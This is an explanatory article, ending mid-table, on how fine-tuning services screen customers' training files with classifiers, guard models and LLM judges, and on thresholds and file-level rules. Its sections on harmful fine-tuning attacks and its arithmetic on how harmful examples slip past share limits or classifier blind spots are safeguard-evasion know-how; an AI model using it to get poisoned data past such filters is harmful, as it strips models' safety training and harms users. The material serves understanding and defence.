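# Per-example moderation of training data uploaded to fine-tuning services

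## What is per-example moderation of training data, and why do vendors do it?

Per-example moderation of training data is a safety check that AI companies run on the files customers upload to train a language model. A classifier model scores each record in the file separately for categories of harmful content, such as violence or hate speech. A record's score doesn't depend on the rest of the file, even if the file contains hundreds of variations on that record. If too many records score too high, the company either refuses to train on the file or removes those records and trains on the rest. OpenAI and Microsoft both filter uploaded files in this general way, and Amazon runs automated tests on training jobs for at least some of the models it hosts.

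### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, which shifts those numbers slightly and so changes how the model behaves. Typical uses are modest. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it mentioned training a model to always answer in German, reliably produce well-formed JSON (a data format that other programs can read), or keep to a company's tone of voice. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. At the 2023 price, three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $2.40.

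In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a data file and the vendor trains the model on its own computers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, explains that the customer chooses the data, while the vendor sets the training method and can filter or alter the data first. The vendor keeps the tuned model's weights and gives the customer an ID to use in requests to its servers, so the customer loses access when the vendor retires the model. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, customers' tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working on 14 January 2027, the same day as GPT-4.1 itself. Someone who downloads an openly published model and tunes it at home doesn't depend on a vendor in this way, but no vendor filters their data either. Per-example moderation is possible because the vendor receives the data before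 training the model.

OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and in July to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, is still extending its own service. In February its employee davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training these two older models, and that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions. In April Microsoft (2026) made training of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, available in more regions.

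### What an example looks like

A training file is plain text with one example per line. Most examples are short conversations made up of a system message with general instructions, one or more user messages with requests, and assistant messages with replies. In one example from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, the system message describes an invented chatbot called Marv as factual and also sarcastic. The user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the assistant plainly names the author. The user then asks for more sarcasm, and the assistant replies that it was "just some guy named William Shakespeare".

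Training teaches the model to produce the assistant messages, given all the text before them, but not to write the instructions or the user's questions. By default, it covers every assistant message in an example, according to a customer quoting OpenAI's documentation in *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. To stop the model from learning to produce one of them, a customer gives it a weight of 0. In the Marv example, the plain answer has weight 0 and the sarcastic one has weight 1, so the model learns to give the sarcastic answer.

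This split between context and reply makes filtering harder than it looks. A harmful request followed by a refusal teaches the model to refuse, while the same request followed by a helpful answer teaches it to comply, and the two examples may share most of their words.

### A tuning job from upload to use

After the customer uploads the file, the vendor checks that every line is a readable example and that there are enough examples. The vendor then runs a content filter, which is the step called per-example moderation. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft's filter covers four groups of harm (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm), and the job fails if the filter detects content above a set severity. The customer receives a message that names the categories and asks for corrected data.

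If the file passes, the vendor trains the model and then runs a safety check on it. OpenAI assesses the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks the model if it fails too many tests in a category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and withholds the model if it gives harmful answers too often. A model that passes is ready for use through its ID.

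The content filter checks the customer's text before training, and the post-training check tests the model's answers afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because a failure at either one gives the customer a message about harm categories. The post-training check can block a model even if its training file looked harmless.

A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the timing of one job. OpenAI's system created the job at 15:31:07, had validated the files seven seconds later, and started the job at 15:31:17. By 16:18:34, about 47 minutes later, it had produced a new model and began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies. The evaluation hit an internal error and restarted twice. After the third attempt, the job failed without any finding that the model had violated a policy. Several other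 customers reported the same fault.

Neither the log nor OpenAI's API shows the content filter as a separate step, so a customer whose data pass sees no sign of it. In the API, a job is always in one of six states: validating files, queued, running, succeeded, failed or cancelled. The filter may run during the seven seconds of validation, but this is an inference.

### The vendors' reasons

OpenAI's main reason for screening training data, stated in its 2023 announcement, was to preserve the original model's safety features through fine-tuning. Those features are largely trained behaviors, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce these behaviors, and researchers found in 2023 that a handful of harmful examples can be enough to undo them.

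A vendor could repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job. According to Huang and colleagues, vendors usually do not, because the safety data are so extensive that repeating the training for each customer takes too much computing, and because the repeat may spoil the skill the customer paid for. Screening the customer's file before training avoids both problems, as long as the screening works.

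Vendors also can't rely on customers to notice the damage. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. As the share of harmful examples in the training file rose, the tuned model gave more harmful answers, while its accuracy on the reviews barely changed. The exact figures should not carry over to commercial models, because the researchers did the safety training themselves and used a far smaller model. But a customer who tested only the film reviews would not have noticed the problem.

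The same survey separates customers who upload harmful data on purpose from customers who have not cleaned the data they collected. It says the second group is more common but gives no count. In both cases the harmful answers come from the vendor's servers, and the survey argues that the vendor therefore could not deny liability.

The other reason is that vendors want to keep some material out of their systems regardless of its effect on a model. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess in most countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company in general terms to protections before a model's release and in its live products. Contracts can also give vendors a reason to exclude material. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts other companies' models on its Bedrock service, including Anthropic's Claude. AWS's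 *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs that automated tests flag as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. Customers who see this error should make sure that their data comply with Anthropic's usage policies.

Both reasons appear in OpenAI's rejection message, which a customer reproduced in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*. OpenAI blocks a file for containing "too many examples" that violate its usage policies, or for attempting to create model outputs that violate them. The message therefore covers both the data and the model that would be trained on it.

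The two reasons usually lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones for content moderation tools. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* advertises this use. The company tuned its model to moderate comments on internet forums, identifying insults and threats among other things, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training examples for such a tool must include insults and threats, but the model learns to reply with only a label. A vendor concerned only with the model's safety habits therefore has little reason to object to these examples, while one that wants no abusive text on its systems has more.

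### What customers want

Customers upload their own records, often from inside a business, and privacy is their first concern. OpenAI promised in 2023 that customers own their data and that nobody uses the data to train other models. Microsoft runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces that serve a single customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. It does not store training data in connection with these evaluations and keeps only the final result, deployable or not. Anthropic says that training data on Bedrock remain in the customer's own cloud environment. Such promises give vendors a reason to use automatic filters that retain little data, but this also means there is little to consult when a customer disputes the result.

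They also want the job to be quick and to know beforehand whether it will go through. A customer on Microsoft's support forum described screening a file with OpenAI's public classifier, removing some conversations, and seeing the job fail anyway with the same error (*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*; "RAI" stands for responsible AI). The customer complained as much about the wasted time as about the rejection, because the system did not show which rows were at fault.

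Moderation can also affect what customers pay. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data, or for a training run whose model fails the later check. *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a May 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, claims that a customer lost $500 because moderation wrongly found harassment in a file about a small programming language. Nobody has verified the account. The customer had apparently already paid for the training, so the post-training check is a more likely cause than the content filter.

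### Scores, flags and errors

OpenAI's Moderation API, a free public classifier separate from the filter inside the fine-tuning service, illustrates the parts of such a system. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each harm category, plus one overall flag. The score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category.

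A threshold is the score at which the classifier raises a flag. OpenAI's guide to the API, *Moderation*, gives the example of a frame from a war film, which the classifier flags for violence with a score of 0.86 but does not flag for graphic violence with a score of 0.38. If the classifier uses a simple cut-off for each category, the threshold is at most 0.86 for violence and above 0.38 for graphic violence.

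A false positive is a flag on an acceptable example. For instance, OpenAI warns in the same guide that the classifier can flag a refusal merely because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable examples that the classifier flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful examples that it flags.

Suppose a file has 1,000 examples, 20 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 15 of the harmful ones and 10 of the 980 acceptable ones. Its detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 10/980, or about 1%. But 10 of its 25 flags, or 40%, are mistakes, because acceptable examples far outnumber harmful ones. If the vendor lowers the threshold, the classifier might flag 18 of the harmful examples and 50 of the acceptable ones. The detection rate rises to 90%, but 50 of the 68 flags are now wrong. Changing the threshold reduces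 one kind of error but increases the other.

After flagging individual examples, the vendor needs a file-level rule to decide whether to accept the file, trim it or reject it. OpenAI's message uses the phrase "too many examples", which suggests that its rule tolerates a few flagged examples. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that a whole job on Microsoft's service failed with 70 flags for violence, on data that her organisation needed for a classifier project.

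## How does a classifier's score on one example become a decision about the file?

The decision depends on both the classifier and the file-level rule. Vendors publish little about the classifiers inside their fine-tuning services, so the best public descriptions are of similar models built mainly to check live conversations. These are either trained classifiers that score a fixed list of categories, guard models that write a verdict, or general models that work from a written policy.

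### Trained classifiers with one score per category

Omni-moderation, the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API, is the documented case. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes an early predecessor that Markov, Zhang and colleagues built at OpenAI. They took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks, one for each harm category. Each network produces one number independently of the others, so a text can score high for violence and low for hate. The team then trained the model on texts that people had labelled by category.

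Collecting the labels was hard because harmful texts are rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% of texts fit any harmful label, and 0.09% fit the self-harm label. So the team used the current version of the classifier to choose most of the texts for labelling, favouring those with high scores and those with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way fit a harmful label.

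Omni-moderation dates from September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. It returns a score for each of 13 categories. Harassment, hate and illicit advice each have a general category and another for cases that involve threats or violence. Sexual content, violence and self-harm also have general categories, with additional ones for sexual content involving minors, graphic violence, stated intent to self-harm and self-harm instructions. The two illicit categories were new in 2024 and cover advice such as how to shoplift. They matter for training data because a polite guide to committing a crime may contain no insults, threats or gore for the older categories to detect.

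OpenAI calibrated the scores to approximate probabilities, so about one in five texts that score 0.2 for violence should be violent. This is reliable only for texts similar to those OpenAI used for calibration. Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, probably because the texts differed in length and form. Training files may differ from chat traffic too. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a filter that used the model with fixed thresholds could start rejecting a file it previously accepted.

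Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI reports it as AUPRC, which approaches 1 when nearly all harmful texts score higher than nearly all acceptable ones. On public test data, AUPRC was 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

A classifier of this type never receives the policy behind its labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common, and it can infer the wrong thing. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples to teach the model that naming a group is not hateful in itself, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

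### Open guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to write a safety verdict on a conversation. Several companies publish theirs for anyone to download, including Meta with its Llama Guard series, so a vendor can run one on its own servers and a customer can check a file with one before uploading it. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Llama Guard judges user prompts and model replies against a set of risk categories and answers in words.

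*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of how extra documents in the context affect guard models, reproduces the prompt used for several of them. The prompt contains a task description, a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, and it tells the model to assess only the last message, which is either the user's or the assistant's. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the message is unsafe, name the violated categories on the second. Software can also use the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe" as a score and compare it with a threshold.

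Alibaba's Qwen team trained its guard model on more than 1.19 million samples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Larger Qwen models labelled most of the data by vote, and the team checked this method against a small human-labelled set. The guard classifies content as safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that the harm depends on the context or the policy. The operator chooses whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

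The choice between strict and loose mode changes the results a great deal. On a public test set from OpenAI, the largest version's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another public set, Aegis, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Neither mode is more accurate on both sets, probably because the sets use different thresholds for what counts as harmful. The report's headline average of 90.0 for this version uses the better mode for each test, but a vendor with one filter for all customers has to choose one mode.

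### LLM judges with a written policy

An LLM judge receives the policy along with the text, so nobody has to label thousands of examples before it can apply that policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to write such a policy. Experts draft it and label a few examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the policy, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and revise it. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. If the volume is too large for GPT-4, they can use its labels to train a much smaller model.

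OpenAI later published two models for this job, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 120b, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The 120b model was right on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. Because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, the share of correct single decisions must be higher than these figures.

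According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a judge working from the policy, and the judge takes more time and computing power. The written reasoning can also include language that does not reflect the policy the judge was supposed to apply, so a vendor that passed it on to a rejected customer could give a false explanation.

### Cost, speed and changes of policy

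A trained classifier takes the least computing power to run, since it processes a text once and produces all its scores together. A guard model has to write a few words, but common guard models are fairly small. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing guard, lists Llama Guard versions with 8 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and Qwen's guards start at 0.6 billion. OpenAI's judges have 20 or 120 billion parameters and write much more text per verdict. OpenAI says that in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of its total computing power.

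Delay matters less for training files than for chat, because nobody is waiting for each verdict and the training itself may take most of an hour. Total cost still matters, because a file may hold thousands of long conversations. A vendor can save money by running a cheap classifier first and sending only the examples it flags to a judge, as OpenAI does for its live products in areas such as biology.

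The ranking of the three methods reverses when the policy changes. A trained classifier needs new labels and more training. With a guard model, the operator can edit the category list in the instructions, though the model will probably do best on categories close to those it was trained on. With a judge, the operator rewrites the policy, which by OpenAI's own estimate cuts the cycle from months to hours.

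### Which part of the example the classifier reads

All three kinds of classifier can score the prompt, the reply or the whole conversation, and the choice can change the result. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and labelled the 41,944 resulting pairs of prompt and reply. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. The prompt and reply labels agreed on just 50.46% of the pairs.

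That figure probably overstates the gap for other kinds of data. Many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, and such a prompt doesn't necessarily ask for anything harmful. But the researchers also tested what the reply adds, by fine-tuning Llama Guard on prompts with their replies and then withholding the replies in the test. Its AUPRC was 0.052 without the replies, barely better than guessing, and 0.885 with them. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better than 0.052, but the researchers did not train one.

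A filter that scores only prompts would penalise a customer whose file teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, because the prompts contain those requests. Scoring only the reply leaves out necessary context, since "Yes, double the dose" can be good or terrible advice depending on the question. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks replies while a model writes them. The guard receives the user's question as context but is instructed to judge only the reply.

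Even a guard that receives both the prompt and the reply may rely mostly on the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe replies in that guard's first training set contained any safe text before the harm began. A guard trained on such data can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. HaloGuard's developers added a second training set, in which half of the examples turn harmful partway through.

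Guard models usually assess only the last message in a conversation, but fine-tuning by default trains the model on every assistant message. A filter built on such a guard would have to run it once for each assistant message, or it would miss harmful replies earlier in the conversation.

### Long texts and images

Some examples are too long for the classifier to process at once, and in others a harmful sentence is a tiny part of the text. A few words can determine the score of a much longer text. When Markov and colleagues removed words one by one for as long as their classifier's score stayed above 0.8, the average text shrank from 722 characters to 16.

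One remedy is to split the text, score each piece and keep the highest score. This stops the rest of the text from lowering the score of a harmful passage, but every piece is another chance for a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces, it will wrongly flag about 1% of examples that have ten pieces. Splitting also removes context. One example in the same paper is a sentence warning that threats to kill immigrants will lead to jail. The sentence is not hateful, but its first half might look hateful on its own.

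Images need separate treatment. Omni-moderation scores images for only six of its 13 categories, those for violence, self-harm and general sexual content. For an image without text, it returns 0 in the other seven, which include sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's documentation says this 0 means the category does not support images, so a filter that treated it as "safe" would be making a serious mistake. OpenAI tells customers never to send suspected child abuse images to omni-moderation and offers approved organisations a separate classifier for them.

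### One threshold per category

A single threshold for all categories would be a poor choice, because some harms are much worse than others and the classifier is more accurate on some categories than others. A vendor might flag sexual content involving minors at a score of 0.05, accepting many false positives, and flag ordinary violence only at 0.8. These numbers are illustrative.

Microsoft's content filtering system rates text and images in each of four categories as safe, low, medium or high severity. Severity measures how bad the content is, rather than the probability that it belongs to a category. A classifier can be nearly certain that a news report describes mild violence, which would mean a high score on OpenAI's scale and a low severity on Microsoft's. Two filters can therefore reach different decisions about an example even if both classifiers are correct.

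An example usually counts as flagged if it exceeds the threshold in any one category, so false positives add up across categories. With 13 categories and a false positive rate of 0.05% in each, the overall rate can reach 0.65%.

### File-level rules

Once it has the flags, a vendor can apply one of three basic rules:

- reject the file if the classifier flags any example
- reject the file if the number or share of flagged examples exceeds a limit
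- drop the flagged examples and train on the rest

Microsoft appears to reject a file if any example is flagged, judging by its description of its filter. OpenAI's rejection message suggests a limit instead, and a customer in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked whether OpenAI adds up risk across the whole file. The thread shows no answer from OpenAI. Google's tuning API has a field that gives the reason for each dropped example. The reasons need not involve harmful content, but the field shows that a service can drop examples from a file and tell the customer why.

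The rules have very different effects on customers who have done nothing wrong. If a file contains 5,000 acceptable examples and the classifier's false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^5000. The table compares rejecting the file on any flag with a limit of 1% of lines, or 50 flags.

| False positive rate | Average flags per file | Files that fail if any flag is enough | Files that fail if the limit is 50 flags |
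|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% | almost none |
| 0.5% | 25 | nearly all | almost none |
| 2% | 100 | nearly all | nearly all |

A false positive rate of 0.01% would be excellent for a classifier, but rejecting a file on any flag would still turn away 39% of these innocent customers. At 0.5%, it would turn away almost all of them, while the 1% limit would let nearly all of them through. The limit stops helping when the false positive rate rises above it. In a sensitive field such as medicine or security, a rate of 2% is plausible, and the limit would then reject nearly every file.

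A small increase in the false positive rate can put most files over the limit of 50. About 5% of the files exceed it at a rate of 0.8%, and about 89% exceed it at 1.2%. Two customers with equally harmless data can get opposite results because one writes about slightly more alarming subjects.

A percentage limit is more likely to reject small files by mistake. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples, and 1% of a file that size is half an example, so a single flag is enough for rejection. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 22% of harmless 50-example files would fail, while nearly all harmless files of 5,000 would pass. A fixed limit of 50 flags would be too lenient on small files, since a file of 50 examples could never exceed it, even if the classifier flagged every one.

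These calculations assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent across examples. In practice, mistakes cluster because the examples in a file tend to resemble each other. If the classifier wrongly flags one forensic report, it will probably flag many of the others in the file. For the same average false positive rate, fewer customers get false flags, but the affected customers get a lot of them.

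Suppose the file also contains 100 harmful examples, and the classifier has a detection rate of 80%. Measured rates vary widely between classifiers and kinds of harm. The classifier flags about 80 of the harmful examples and, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 25 of the acceptable ones. The file is rejected under either the any-flag rule or the 1% limit. If the vendor instead drops the flagged examples and trains on the rest, about 20 harmful examples remain among nearly 5,000 acceptable ones. They make up only 0.4% of the remaining file, but may still be enough to weaken the model's safety training.

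Dropping flagged examples also deprives the customer of 25 acceptable ones. These are the acceptable examples closest to the harm categories, and they may be the most valuable in the file for a customer building a moderation tool. Dropping would not have helped Ayala's organisation, which needed the flagged data.

A limit on the share of flagged examples can let harmful examples through in large files. If the same 100 harmful examples are in a file of 20,000, the classifier flags about 180 examples, including some by mistake, and the limit is 200. The file will usually pass, and if the vendor counts flags but doesn't remove the flagged examples, all 100 harmful examples go into training. A vendor can partly fix this by rejecting files above the limit and removing flagged examples from files below it, which in this case again leaves 20 harmful examples.

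By this arithmetic, rejecting a file on any flag is far safer if the classifier's mistakes are again independent. At a detection rate of 80%, a file with only three harmful examples would get through less than 1% of the time. But a classifier that fails to recognise one kind of harm will tend to miss every example of it, so a file containing only that kind of harm would probably get no flags and pass under all three rules.

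## What is known about OpenAI's filter?

OpenAI has not published a full description of its filter. It named two components when it opened its fine-tuning service in 2023, and it later published rules for images and a short notice about reinforcement fine-tuning data. Its current guides to supervised, vision and reinforcement fine-tuning do not give the filter's categories or thresholds for text. Most of the other evidence is error messages that customers copied into OpenAI's developer forum.

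### The 2023 announcement

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said that it passed training data through its Moderation API and "a GPT-4 powered moderation system". The GPT-4 system was probably an LLM judge applying a written policy, a method OpenAI also described in 2023, but it could have been a smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels.

OpenAI did not explain how the Moderation API and the GPT-4 system worked together. If a flag from either one counted against an example, the pair would catch more harmful examples than the Moderation API alone but would also wrongly flag more harmless ones. If the GPT-4 system only reviewed what the Moderation API had flagged, the pair would wrongly flag fewer harmless examples but would let through any harmful example that the Moderation API missed.

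The statement may also be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's schedule of model retirements, the last text-only models behind the Moderation API shut down on 27 October 2025, and the original GPT-4 was due to follow on 23 October 2026. These dates apply to public access, so OpenAI could still run these models internally. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it checks ChatGPT conversations with "an internal version" of the Moderation API, but it has not said whether it uses that version on training files.

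### What the error messages reveal

Early error messages were more informative than later ones. In *Mental health training data warning*, a forum thread probably from late 2023, a research student tried to tune a small model on 800 examples that included posts about mental health. The job failed with a message that the file had not passed "moderation safety checks", and the message named the Moderation API as the tool for finding violations. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a thread from December 2023, a healthcare customer knew which lines the filter had flagged and ran them through the public Moderation API, which flagged none of them.

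By the summer of 2024, when customers began tuning GPT-4o mini, OpenAI had switched to the message about "too many examples" that violate its usage policies. The customer who started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic classifying political debate, posted the message in full. The message includes no line numbers, categories or counts. Another customer in the thread asked whether OpenAI had stopped telling people which lines were at fault. In some reports from 2025, the word "unsafe" replaces "invalid" in the description of the file, but the message is otherwise the same.

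One customer in the thread was able to train on examples that the public Moderation API had flagged, which gives some support to the idea that OpenAI tolerates a few flagged examples. But it's unclear from the wording whether the limit is a number or a share of the file, or whether it is the same for every category. It would be strange if OpenAI tolerated as much sexual content involving minors as crude language.

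The reference to usage policies suggests that the filter may cover more than the 13 categories of the Moderation API, none of which concerns politics. Two customers in the thread blamed political content for their rejections. One had uploaded tweets and the other election campaign emails. This is weak evidence, because the tweets also contained offensive language.

The message's second clause, about attempts to create violating model outputs, may refer only to the assistant messages, which the model learns to produce. It may also mean that OpenAI judges the purpose of the file as a whole, which would go beyond per-example moderation. Since the same message covers both causes, a customer can't tell which one applied.

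In a reply that the academic posted, OpenAI's support team recommended removing problematic examples and checking the data with the Moderation API first, but did not say how many violations were allowed. Support later encouraged the academic to try again, this time with no more success. The academic used a public collection of tweets that researchers use to test whether software can detect a writer's position on an issue, and the file failed with the same message.

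### Differences from the public Moderation API

Customers who followed the advice to check their data first often still had their files rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI rejected a customer's file even though the public classifier flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.001, far below any usual setting. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one customer removed 17 flagged examples out of 900 and got the same error. Another removed every example flagged in any category, which left 6% of the original file, and still failed. A third also removed every flagged example and succeeded.

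If these reports are accurate, they rule out one of the two designs described above, in which GPT-4 reviews only the examples that the Moderation API flags. That system could not reject a file with no flagged examples. The filter would have to either run a second check on examples that the Moderation API passes or use a different classifier.

Some of the failures might also have occurred because customers scored the text differently than OpenAI does. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the customer's script joined all the messages in an example before scoring them. If OpenAI scores each message separately, a short harmful reply could get a high score from the filter and a low one from the script, because the rest of the conversation dilutes it. A percentage limit might also explain why the customer who kept only 6% of the data still failed. If the filter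 flagged examples that the public classifier had passed, those examples would make up a larger share of the smaller file.

These reports don't show how often the filter and the public classifier disagree. Customers whose files passed both had no reason to post, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked the files. Controlled tests, in which researchers upload data with known contents, are better evidence of this.

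The result also seems to depend on which model the customer wants to tune. Three customers in two threads reported that OpenAI accepted their data, or data for the same task, for GPT-3.5 Turbo but not for newer models. One of them had the same file rejected for GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and every version of GPT-4o. OpenAI may apply a stricter filter to more capable models, which can do more harm if a customer removes their safety training, but it has not said so.

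Even the same model may not always give the same result. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* started two jobs at the same time with data that was identical except for the label on the instruction messages, which was "system" in one job and "developer" in the other. One job finished and the other failed moderation. The label may affect the filter, or the file may have been close to the limit and an LLM judge may have varied slightly between runs. This is a single report, and the customer suspected a bug.

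The same customer found that OpenAI sometimes blocked the validation file instead of the training file. Customers use a validation file to measure a model's progress, and the model doesn't train on it. If OpenAI blocks such files, its filter applies even to data that cannot affect the model's behaviour.

### Images

OpenAI added image training for GPT-4o in October 2024, and its rules for images are much more specific than those for text. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training and excludes those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated programs). It also skips images that are too large, have the wrong format or are at a URL its servers can't reach.

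The guide gives no reason for this rule. Most images of people are harmless, so the rule must have a different purpose from a filter for violence or hate. It is probably meant to limit what the finished model can do, such as identify strangers from photographs or solve CAPTCHAs for a spammer.

The rule also shows that OpenAI uses at least one classifier besides the public Moderation API, which has no category for people, faces or CAPTCHAs. A customer in *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* noticed this after trying to use the public classifier to find out why images were missing.

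The main account of how the image filter works comes from an October 2024 forum thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*. A customer, wguo6358, complained that OpenAI was rejecting ordinary pictures of industrial settings. The error message by then listed three possible causes (a policy violation, an inaccessible image or an image that was too large), so the customer first suspected a firewall.

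A poster who wrote as an OpenAI employee replied that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was working on more specific ones. The forum shows no proof of the poster's employment, but the poster looked up the customer's file and listed 12 lines to check, which would take access to OpenAI's systems. The customer then realised that some of the pictures accidentally included human faces. The rejections were therefore probably correct under OpenAI's rules, and the vague message had hidden the reason.

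A message that identified every flagged line would help someone with harmful data revise the file until it passed, which is an understandable reason to be vague, but it would also help an honest customer fix the file. The remark concerned images, but it could also explain why the messages about text files lost their line numbers. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The same poster described two levels of response. Serious violations block the whole file, and OpenAI can then tell the customer which examples caused the problem. For lesser violations, it skips the example and gives only general reasons. In a later reply, the poster said that OpenAI had also considered blurring images instead of skipping them, but decided that blurring would more often leave customers with a model that performed poorly for no obvious reason. The poster also confirmed that cartoon people count as people, and said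 that only partners whose use OpenAI had reviewed could get an exception, which customers could not get by paying more.

OpenAI also limits how many images it will skip, but it has not published the limit. In *Vision Finetuning failure*, a customer training on Pokémon pictures received a message that the job had failed because "too many images were skipped due to moderation". For images, OpenAI therefore combines two of the basic file-level rules, dropping flagged examples and rejecting the file if there are too many.

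OpenAI's messages became a little more specific. *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, from early 2025, describes a job in which OpenAI skipped 1,730 of a customer's 9,443 examples, or 18%. The job listed five reasons for the whole group, including faces, children and invalid formats, so the customer could not tell which reason applied to which picture. The customer believed that nearly all the pictures showed plants.

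### Reinforcement and preference data

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer provides prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that the training set must first pass automated screening "for product safety reasons", and that test sets are screened too. OpenAI doesn't list the screening categories or thresholds.

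OpenAI says that screening starts when the customer starts a job, rather than at upload, and takes longer for large files. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay. OpenAI also warns that scanning images may slow down file validation, so the image check evidently happens during validation. The text filter may run then too.

A log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a 2026 thread, suggests that OpenAI may reuse results for ordinary text as well. Validation began and finished within the same second, which seems too fast for a language model to read a whole training file, and the customer had already run two similar jobs. However, a customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained that the same dataset was blocked a month later. Re-uploading data may trigger a new check, or OpenAI may reuse results only for reinforcement fine-tuning.

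The notice mentions screening the two data files but not the grader. This omission matters because the grader determines which answers the training rewards. A filter that scores only the prompts and any reference answers has less information than one that can score the replies the model will learn, so more depends on the check of the finished model.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, teaching it to favour the better reply in each pair. The 2023 announcement covered training data in general, so OpenAI probably screens these pairs as well, but I know of no statement that confirms it. The pairs would need separate treatment, since a customer may include a harmful reply as the worse one to teach the model to avoid it.

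### The safety check on the finished model

OpenAI's fine-tuning guides list the 13 categories of the post-training check. The Moderation API also has 13, which makes the two lists easy to confuse, but only nine appear in both:

| In both lists | Only in the post-training check | Only in the Moderation API |
|---|---|---|
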